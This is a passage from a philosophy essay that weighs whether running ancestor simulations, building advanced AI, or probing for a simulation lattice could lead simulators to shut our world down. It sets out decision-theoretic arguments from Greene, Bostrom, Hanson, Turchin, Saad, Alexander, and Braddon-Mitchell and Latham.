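What she should do depends partly on which theory of rational choice is right. Evidential decision theory tells her to evaluate an act by how good she would expect things to be on learning that she had done it. The original and the simulated Margarets have the same reasons, so she should expect them to choose alike. Suppose there would be one original and a million copies. If she runs the program, they all do, and her chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001. The expected value of running it is therefore

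(1 − 1,000,000) / 1,000,001 ≈ −0.999998

Not running it is worth 0, so she should leave it alone.

Under causal decision theory, she should evaluate an act by what it would cause, and her choice cannot cause her to be simulated. If *p* is her probability that running the program would end her, the expected value of running it is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 50% and negative when it is above.

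But *p* depends on what she expects to do. She is either the original Margaret or a copy of her, so having finished the program, she knows that the original finished it too. She doesn't know whether the original runs it, but her own inclination is good evidence. The more confident she becomes that she will run the program, the more confident she should be that she is simulated and that running it will kill her. If she then decides against it, she has reason to think that there are no simulated Margarets and that running it would be safe.

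Some causal decision theorists, including Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, think that cases like this have no stable answer, so causal decision theory recommends neither option. Greene replies that their analysis leads to bad choices in a related puzzle, where it implies that people should not use a randomizing device that would save half of those who used it. He sides with the philosophers who find it intuitively irrational to run the program.

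The disagreement matters less when the stakes are more realistic. Greene deliberately made the results as good as death is bad. If death is 1,000 times as bad as the results are good, the expected value of running the program is (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 1,001. Margaret's probability of being simulated is almost the same as her probability of running the program, so running it looks worthwhile only while she is more than 99.9% sure that she won't run it.

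Even before the program is finished, she should conclude that she is simulated if she expects to run it, and that she is not if she expects to refrain for reasons that the original would share. Greene adds that she should not write the program at all unless she has a reason to develop it other than running it. He suggests that we may be in a similar position, and should believe that we live at the basement level but decline to run ancestor simulations if we ever get the chance.

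### How far our situation resembles Margaret's

Margaret knows that a simulated person who runs the program will die, whereas we do not know that running ancestor simulations would end our world, even if we are simulated. Greene argues that this uncertainty makes little difference, because scientists already accept that it is irrational to run an experiment that might destroy us unless the chance of that is exceedingly small. He says that if the safety review for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, had found even a 0.001% chance of a giant implosion, the expected rewards would have had to be extreme for the work to continue, and the physicists would have had to prove that no safer research could bring similar benefits.

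If there is a one-third chance that we are simulated, the overall risk stays below the 0.001% standard only if the chance that our simulators would respond to nesting with a shutdown is below about 1 in 33,000. Nobody knows enough about simulators to be that confident. The standard also assumes that doing nothing is safe, as it was at CERN. If Bradbury was right about what simulators want to see, a civilization that refused to run simulations might lose their interest, so refusing would carry a risk too. Greene's case would then depend on nesting being more likely than refusal to trigger a shutdown. The computing resources that nesting would require give some support for that, but hardly enough to rule out the alternative.

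Greene also relies on Bostrom's view that creating ancestor simulations would be strong evidence that we are simulated ourselves. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that it need not be. Thomas imagines a basement world that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more that create none. About 99% of these worlds contain no simulations, so learning that your world does contain some is evidence that you are *not* simulated.

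In this example, though, learning that your world runs simulations still leaves you 99% confident that you are simulated. There are 10,100 simulated worlds and one original, so the odds that you are simulated start at 10,100 to 1. Of the worlds that run simulations, 100 are simulated and one is not, so the odds fall to 100 to 1. The effect would be larger if Hanson was right that most simulations stop early. If only one simulated history in a million reached the point of running its own simulations, and there were a million simulated histories for each original, anyone who reached that point would have an even chance of being in an original world. Margaret doesn't get this reassurance, because every simulated Margaret reaches the same decision.

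Simulators might permit some nesting. Greene answers that we could not know how many levels they allow, and that they might prefer to use all their computing power on simulations that contain no others. Arithmetic supports him, because if each civilization ran a million simulations and the simulators permitted three levels, all but about one in a million simulated histories would be on the third level, where running another simulation would break the rule.

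Simulators might also rescue us, for instance by moving everyone into a pleasant afterlife before switching off our world. Greene compares this hope to speculative theology, since people's moral beliefs differ widely even now and we cannot predict those of posthumans. Turchin and colleagues propose that humanity allow simulations of past minds only if those minds go on to such an afterlife, which could run slowly to save computing power. By Greene's reasoning, adopting that policy would be some evidence that our simulators had adopted it too, though weak evidence if they were very different from us.

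The most important difference may be that Margaret's simulator is Margaret herself, while ours might be reckless or might not care much about being shut down. Greene accepts that ancestor simulations might one day be so easy to run that individuals could decide for themselves whether to do so, but he says the same of nuclear weapons and destructive nanobots. If advanced civilizations survive those technologies, it will be because they value their survival and learn to stop people from using such weapons. He would expect those civilizations to be at least as careful with ancestor simulations.

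Turchin and colleagues are less convinced. They think Greene's reasoning works best if the simulators are our descendants and loses its force if they are not human. One could reply that any rational simulators would use the same decision logic as we do, but Turchin and colleagues expect that in an infinite universe some non-human or risk-taking simulators would go ahead anyway.

This damages only part of Greene's argument. If our simulators do not reason as we do, our decision not to run simulations is weak evidence about theirs, and we can no longer infer from it that we live at the basement level. But running simulations is still dangerous, because aliens have limited computing power too. Greene makes much the same point and adds that the case for refraining would then be stronger. Margaret could talk herself into thinking that she was safe because she had decided to refrain, but we could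 not.

### Other technology and advanced AI

If using too much computing power can end our world, nested simulations might not be the only danger, because population growth and the exploration of other planets would also increase the computing power needed to simulate humanity. It seems absurd to give those up for that reason. Greene replies that they need a limited and, in principle, predictable amount of computing, as would a huge computer that did nothing but prove theorems, while ancestor simulations could multiply without limit unless something stopped them. He concludes that ancestor simulations are at least the greater risk.

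A predictable computing load can still be too large. The planet-sized computer described above would multiply the computation needed to run our simulation by at least 10¹⁵, even if it only proved theorems. Greene's distinction explains why simulators would need some rule about nesting, but it does not show that they would tolerate everything else. Bostrom originally worried about any posthuman civilization, whatever it did with its computers.

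Turchin and colleagues apply the worry to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work. They suspect that many simulators want to study how such AI arises. Stopping the simulation before the AI began to improve itself would lose the most interesting data, but continuing for long would take a prohibitive amount of computing power. The new superintelligence would probably run its own simulations, in which further superintelligences would do the same. They therefore expect shutdown soon after the superintelligence appears, although they suggest that a benevolent AI might merge with its creator instead.

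On this account, the computing load comes mainly from what the AI does, so creating it would not automatically lead to shutdown. Turchin and colleagues say that as we approach such AI, we will have to decide whether to let it run simulations, which is Margaret's choice on a larger scale. An AI that understood Greene's argument might also decline to run them.

Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, gives a different reason why advanced AI might lead to shutdown. The simulators might fear that a superintelligent system would escape, and might stop any simulation in which one appeared or seemed likely to appear. Even progress toward superintelligence would then raise the risk, and keeping the AI from running simulations would not help. Saad allows that superintelligence might reduce other catastrophic risks, and perhaps even the risk of shutdown.

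Saad also argues that the apparent absence of other advanced civilizations should raise our estimate of the risk. If our universe contained many of them and was still running, that would be some evidence that simulators tolerate advanced technology. We see no sign of any, so perhaps nobody in our universe has yet been able to trigger a shutdown.

### Would every civilization refrain?

Harris uses the danger to argue that we are probably not simulated. Any civilization that cannot rule out being simulated has a selfish reason not to run simulations of conscious people. Even if the basement computer, which runs every level of simulation, could handle that civilization's own simulations, the people in them might create more, until one of these overloaded it. Simulators at a lower level might also foresee the overload and act first to protect themselves. If nearly every civilization reasons this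 way, then Bostrom's second alternative is true, and almost no civilizations able to run such simulations do so.

People have not always been so prudent about climate change or nuclear weapons. Harris answers that those dangers persist largely because of ignorance and because each country can gain by acting in ways that hurt everyone. He argues that each civilization, by contrast, has its own reason to avoid running simulations, whatever others do. He also thinks a civilization advanced enough to run them has probably learned to take threats to its existence seriously.

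But the fear of shutdown would have to deter almost every civilization. Suppose that all civilizations become posthuman and that 99.9% of them never run an ancestor simulation. If each of the rest runs a million, simulated histories still outnumber original ones by a thousand to one. Turchin and colleagues likewise object that some civilizations may accept the risk.

The comparison with other dangerous technologies also helps less than Greene and Harris suggest. Nanobots would destroy a reckless civilization wherever it lived, so the survivors would tend to be careful ones. But a reckless civilization at the basement level can run any number of ancestor simulations without risking shutdown. Even if such civilizations were rare, most people with experiences like ours could be living in their simulations.

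## Would finding out that we are simulated get us shut down?

Simulators might stop our simulation because we had found out about them, and refusing to run simulations ourselves would not prevent that. Hanson wrote in 2001 that if simulations tend to end when enough of the people in them become confident that they are simulated, anyone who wants to live long might want to stop that confidence from spreading. But he thought a normal amount of talk about being simulated was safe. If many people in the simulators' own past said that they were probably simulated, a similar number could say so in our world, and it might even be a problem if too few did.

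Mark Walker, who had seen a draft, raised much the same objection as Finney on the mailing list. The simulators might want to observe people who don't know they are simulated, or to see what happens when people find out. Hanson replied on 15 March 2001 that simulators studying their own history would want us to suspect the truth but not have proof of it, because many of their ancestors had suspected the same thing and none had proof.

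### What a probe would look for

Proof would have to come from observation, and physicists have suggested where to look. They already simulate tiny pieces of the universe to calculate how the strong nuclear force behaves, replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, or lattice, a few femtometers across (a femtometer is roughly the size of a proton). Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would notice if somebody had simulated our whole universe the same way.

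On a cubic grid, a particle moving along an axis behaves slightly differently from one moving diagonally, but the difference is negligible unless the particle's wavelength is close to the grid spacing. Wavelengths shrink as energy rises, so the difference would be easiest to detect in the most energetic particles known, cosmic rays from deep space.

The grid also sets a maximum energy for particles, which is higher the finer the spacing. Ordinary physics predicts that cosmic-ray protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should lose energy by colliding with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and observatories do see a drop in the number of cosmic rays at very high energies. Particles can reach such energies only if the grid spacing is no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometers, or a trillionth of the size of a proton. If the spacing is close to that figure, the grid may be causing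 the drop, and the directions of the most energetic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. If it is much finer, the collisions cause the drop and the grid's effect can't be seen. Beane and colleagues also derived limits from the magnetism of the muon and from measurements of the strength of electromagnetism, but these would allow a grid hundreds or thousands of times coarser.

The test could detect only crude simulations. Beane and colleagues assumed the kind of lattice calculation that needs the least computing power. Physicists have already improved on it in ways that would hide most of the signs, and Beane and colleagues thought only the very earliest universe simulations were likely to use it. They still concluded that simulators with finite resources would need a grid of some size, so discovery would always be possible in principle. Bostrom is more doubtful, because he thinks a uniform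 grid over the entire observable universe would be absurdly wasteful. The simulators could take shortcuts instead, in which case there might be no grid to find.

Greene wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet carried out any of the proposed experiments. Turchin and colleagues count two, but one is the cosmic-ray study, which only drew limits from existing measurements. The other measured how often radiation flips bits in computer memory. If the radiation came from the simulators' world, the error rate should not depend on where in our world the computer was. The rate fell in a shielded underground bunker, so the errors appear to originate in our world.

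The search for evidence that we are simulated still consists mostly of proposals. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of advanced civilizations, lists the cosmic-ray pattern as something to look for, along with drifting physical constants, brief local violations of conservation laws, and evidence that nature avoids states that would be too hard to compute.

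### Greene's case against looking

Greene thinks such experiments may not be worth the risk, and compares them to playing a round of Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A shot would prove that the gun was loaded but kill you, while no shot, which he calls the boring result, would be weak evidence that it is empty. The test makes sense only if the boring result is worth a great deal to you.

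A probe that finds nothing is very weak evidence that we are not simulated. Chalmers explains in Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* that nobody can prove we are not simulated, because any evidence we get could be simulated too. If you think there is a one-third chance that we are simulated, and that 1% of simulations have a grid coarse enough to detect, finding nothing should lower your estimate from 33.3% to 33.1%. Surviving a round of Russian roulette would be stronger evidence that the gun was empty. If you thought a six-chamber revolver was equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet, surviving a round would lower the chance that it was loaded from 50% to about 45%.

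Greene calls the other outcome, finding a clear abnormality, the shocking result. He argues that it would show we are simulated, whether the abnormality was a real feature of our world or an illusion the program created. This conclusion is too hasty, since an unsimulated universe might also have a grid, and Beane and colleagues mention other theories in which physics has a preferred direction. But a cubic pattern in the cosmic rays would convince many people, and their beliefs, correct or not, would change the course of history.

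That change creates the danger because it brings back the relevance problem. If simulators are studying unsimulated history, a discovery that only simulated people can make might ruin their data, and they might stop the run. Greene makes one exception for simulations designed to study what happens when people find out they are simulated.

He made the case to a wider public in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (New York Times, 2019), which compares the simulators to researchers testing a drug. If patients learn whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, the researchers have to cancel the trial. The comparison also fits Hanson's distinction between suspicion and proof, because patients know from the start that they may be on the placebo, and this does not harm the trial.

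Greene distinguishes probes from philosophical theorizing for the same reason. People at the basement level can also invent the simulation argument and find it persuasive, so our history does not diverge from theirs when we do. Bostrom agrees that philosophical arguments are safe in this respect. He also agrees that we should probably not run an experiment that could settle the question, although he doubts that anyone can design one. Similarly, he thinks trying to hack the simulation is foolish because it cannot work, and would be more foolish if it could. He compares it to banging two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion. Beane and colleagues were less cautious, and suggested in a footnote that evidence of a simulation would make it interesting to consider communicating with the simulator, or even controlling the simulation.

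Greene's reasoning can be put as a formula. Let *s* be the probability that we are simulated, *d* the probability that the probe would reveal it if we are, and *k* the probability that the discovery would lead to shutdown. Let *V* be the value of knowing and *L* the loss from a shutdown. If a null result is worth nothing, the expected value of the probe is

*sd*(*V* − *kL*)

This is negative whenever *k* is greater than *V*/*L*, however small *s* and *d* are. If shutdown would be a million times as bad as the knowledge would be good, any *k* above one in a million is too high. Thinking the simulation hypothesis improbable reduces the probe's expected benefit and expected cost in the same proportion, so it does not help justify the probe.

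The weak premise here is that a null result is worth nothing. Such a result may tell us almost nothing about simulation and still be good physics. Vidal and colleagues endorse the rule that every search for alien civilizations should be planned to give interesting results even if it finds none. Observatories already study high-energy cosmic rays for other reasons. If that work is worth *B* whatever it finds, the expected value becomes *B* + *sd*(*V* − *kL*), and a small enough *s* or *d* does make the experiment worth running. Greene's argument also applies to more than deliberate probes. An astronomer who had never heard of the simulation hypothesis would find a cubic pattern just as shocking, so avoiding the risk entirely might mean giving up some ordinary astronomy.

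### Is this Pascal's Wager?

Greene says the most common response to his argument is that it reinvents Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. He thinks the standard objections to Pascal do not apply to his own argument. One objection is that a person might give God's existence a probability of zero, but anyone who gave the simulation hypothesis a probability of zero would have no interest in testing it. Another is that infinite value makes no sense or makes the argument invalid, but Greene's argument relies only on a large finite loss.

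The remaining objection is that there might be a different God, who rewards different behavior. Greene says this defeats Pascal's wager only because the rewards are infinite. If a rival God also offers an infinite reward, betting on him has infinite expected value too, even if he is very unlikely to exist, so we can't use expected value to choose between the bets. With finite values, we can compare how probable and how bad the different possibilities are.

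Greene is right that finite values make this an ordinary argument about risk, but they don't eliminate the rival possibilities. Simulators might be waiting for us to discover the truth, and might end the simulation if we never try. Greene has to show that such simulators are less probable than ones who would stop us for succeeding. His evidence is that people now use simulations to study what would have happened under other conditions.

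### Could the simulators hide the evidence?

Scott Alexander answered the essay in *Don't Fear The Simulators*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argues that the simulators must be monitoring us if they are to react to our discovery, and that anything able to monitor a whole world can presumably read the New York Times. They would know about the experiments years in advance, and could correct whatever flaw the experiments were going to expose or make the instruments report the wrong data. Alexander finds it odd to imagine simulators powerful enough to create a universe and attentive enough to notice our discovery, but unable to respond to a published warning.

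He adds that the simulators would probably be running thousands or millions of universes, and ours would not be the first to think of such a test. They would surely have fixed the problem by now instead of destroying every world that reached that stage. He also expects any civilization to philosophize about simulations at some point, though Greene already accepts that this is harmless.

Alexander rejects the premise that a successful probe could surprise capable simulators. The relevance problem, which Greene also raised against altering a simulated world's physics, is a weak objection to faking a null result. The probe would find nothing at the basement level, so the fake would bring our history closer to the one the simulators wanted to study.

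It does not cover simulators who rely on a simple automatic check. Someone running millions of histories might find it easier to discard any in which the inhabitants announced that they were simulated than to repair each one. Simulators who did not monitor us at all would be less of a threat, because they might not notice the discovery until the run was over.

Turchin and colleagues suggest that simulators could also rewind the simulation and correct the fault. If they went back a few days, we would lose only those days, but going back a century would remove nearly everyone now alive. Those people might never be born in the new version, so for them a rewind would be little better than a shutdown.

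Alexander worries more about excessive demand for computing power, as do Turchin and colleagues. Simulators can hide a flaw with few resources, but hiding it does not give them more computing power. Alexander thinks that by the time this matters we will have superintelligences to advise us.

### Would the simulators mind?

Saad includes awareness of the simulation among the possible triggers of shutdown, but cites Alexander and the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham for reasons to think it is not a risk. In a paper published online in 2022, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply to Greene with a series of arguments, each meant to hold even if the ones before it fail.

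They begin by questioning whether simulators would care only about unsimulated worlds. Suppose there are *n* levels of reality, counting the basement, and we are equally likely to be on any of the simulated ones. Our simulators are at the basement level only if we are on the level directly above it, so the probability of that is

1 / (*n* − 1)

If we are simulated, and equally likely to be at any simulated level, the chance that our simulators are not simulated themselves is 100% with two levels of reality, 50% with three and 10% with eleven. Simulators who suspected that they were simulated would want to know what happens to a society that finds out it is simulated. They might even shut down simulations that seemed unlikely to find out.

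The formula probably understates their case because it treats all simulated levels as equally likely. If each civilization ran a million simulations, nearly all simulated histories would be on the last level. Even with only three levels, about one in a million simulated histories would be run from the basement. But if fear of shutdown keeps simulated civilizations from running simulations, as Greene recommends, there may be only two levels. Our simulators would then be at the basement, although they could not be sure of it.

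This undermines Greene's premise that simulators want to study only unsimulated history. But a discovery that we are simulated would not necessarily suit every project. Simulated historians who wanted to know how world wars affect political systems might find the discovery as unwelcome as anyone else would.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham next suppose that the simulators do care only about ordinary events in an unsimulated world. They argue that discovering we are simulated would hardly affect such events. Trees and clouds would still be real, and we would still have to deal with climate change, pandemics and war. A climate scientist would have no reason to change fields, and most of the disruption would be in fundamental physics. They also doubt that people would lose their sense of making their own decisions. Many people already believe that an agent created the world, and early data from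 one of the two philosophers suggest that believing other agents control the world has very little effect on people's sense of free will.

If that is right, Greene loses the premise he needs most, that the discovery would substantially change history. But the comparison with religion is not very reassuring, because belief in a creator has inspired laws, wars and cathedrals. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that such effects may come from the history and culture around religions rather than the belief itself. But a simulation discovery could acquire its own culture. People might try to contact the simulators, or follow Hanson's advice and stop saving money.

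Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that even if history does change a great deal, simulators might still want the data. A faulty instrument or a fluke could convince people at the basement level that they were simulated, with the same social effects as a real discovery. Simulators who wondered what would happen to their own society in that case could find out by watching ours. More generally, studying what would have happened requires some departure from what did happen, and a successful probe is one such departure.

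This shows that the data would be useful to somebody, but perhaps not to the people running our simulation. Whether a discovery spoils their work also depends on when it happens. A discovery today could spoil only a study of what happens from now on. It could not spoil data about the causes of the First World War, which the simulators would have had for more than a century of our time.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham finally consider accidents. A successful probe might crash the program, or change the simulated laws of nature so that the world turned to gas. They think this would take terrible programming, and they see no reason to expect a probe to be more dangerous than anything else we do. They answer further appeals to precaution by arguing that simulators might equally want us to probe and shut us down if we did not. A rule of avoiding every possible catastrophe would then require us both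 to run the experiment and not to run it.

That objection works against a rule based on bare possibilities, but it refutes Greene's expected-value argument only if the two dangers are about equally probable. It also leaves out an advantage of waiting, which is that we can run a probe later but cannot take back a discovery. Delay would be dangerous only if simulators who wanted us to find out were impatient.

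A crash would end the world whatever the simulators were interested in, so Braddon-Mitchell and Latham are not quite right to claim that probes could endanger a simulation only if all of their arguments were mistaken. Their claim is closer to the truth for deliberate shutdown. If each of the three arguments about the simulators' interests has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If there is also a one-third chance that we are simulated, a probe must have less than about a 0.4% chance of detecting a simulation to keep the risk below 0.001%, the level Greene considered too high for a physics experiment. A search for a crude grid might well meet that condition, but a more powerful test might not, unless the simulators would fake its result.

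### Does our survival so far count as evidence?

People have discussed the simulation argument openly since 2001, and we have not been shut down. Turchin and colleagues, writing about twenty years into the discussion, take this as weak evidence that our simulators tolerate it. They consider it weak because even if simulators had shut down most of the worlds where people began discussing the argument, people in the remaining worlds would still see that they had survived.

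How much this weakens the evidence depends on what we want to know. Suppose that half of all simulators tolerate such talk, and that the other half have a 5% chance each year of ending a simulation in which it occurs. After 25 years, about 28% of the intolerant simulators' simulations would still be running, and they would make up about 22% of all those still running. If we are simulated, we can therefore lower our probability of having intolerant simulators from 50% to about 22%, even though no observers remain in the simulations that ended. But we could not conclude that shutdowns are rare, since more than a third of all simulations in this example have already ended.

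A conclusion is harder to draw if all simulators follow the same policy and we do not know what it is. Everyone who asks the question will be in a world that has survived, whether the simulators are tolerant or not.

This record concerns talk about being simulated, which Hanson and Greene both expected to be safe. Turchin and colleagues suggest that simulating the twenty-first century may be impossible without including some scientists who think they are simulated. Greene warned about a successful probe, and there has not been one.
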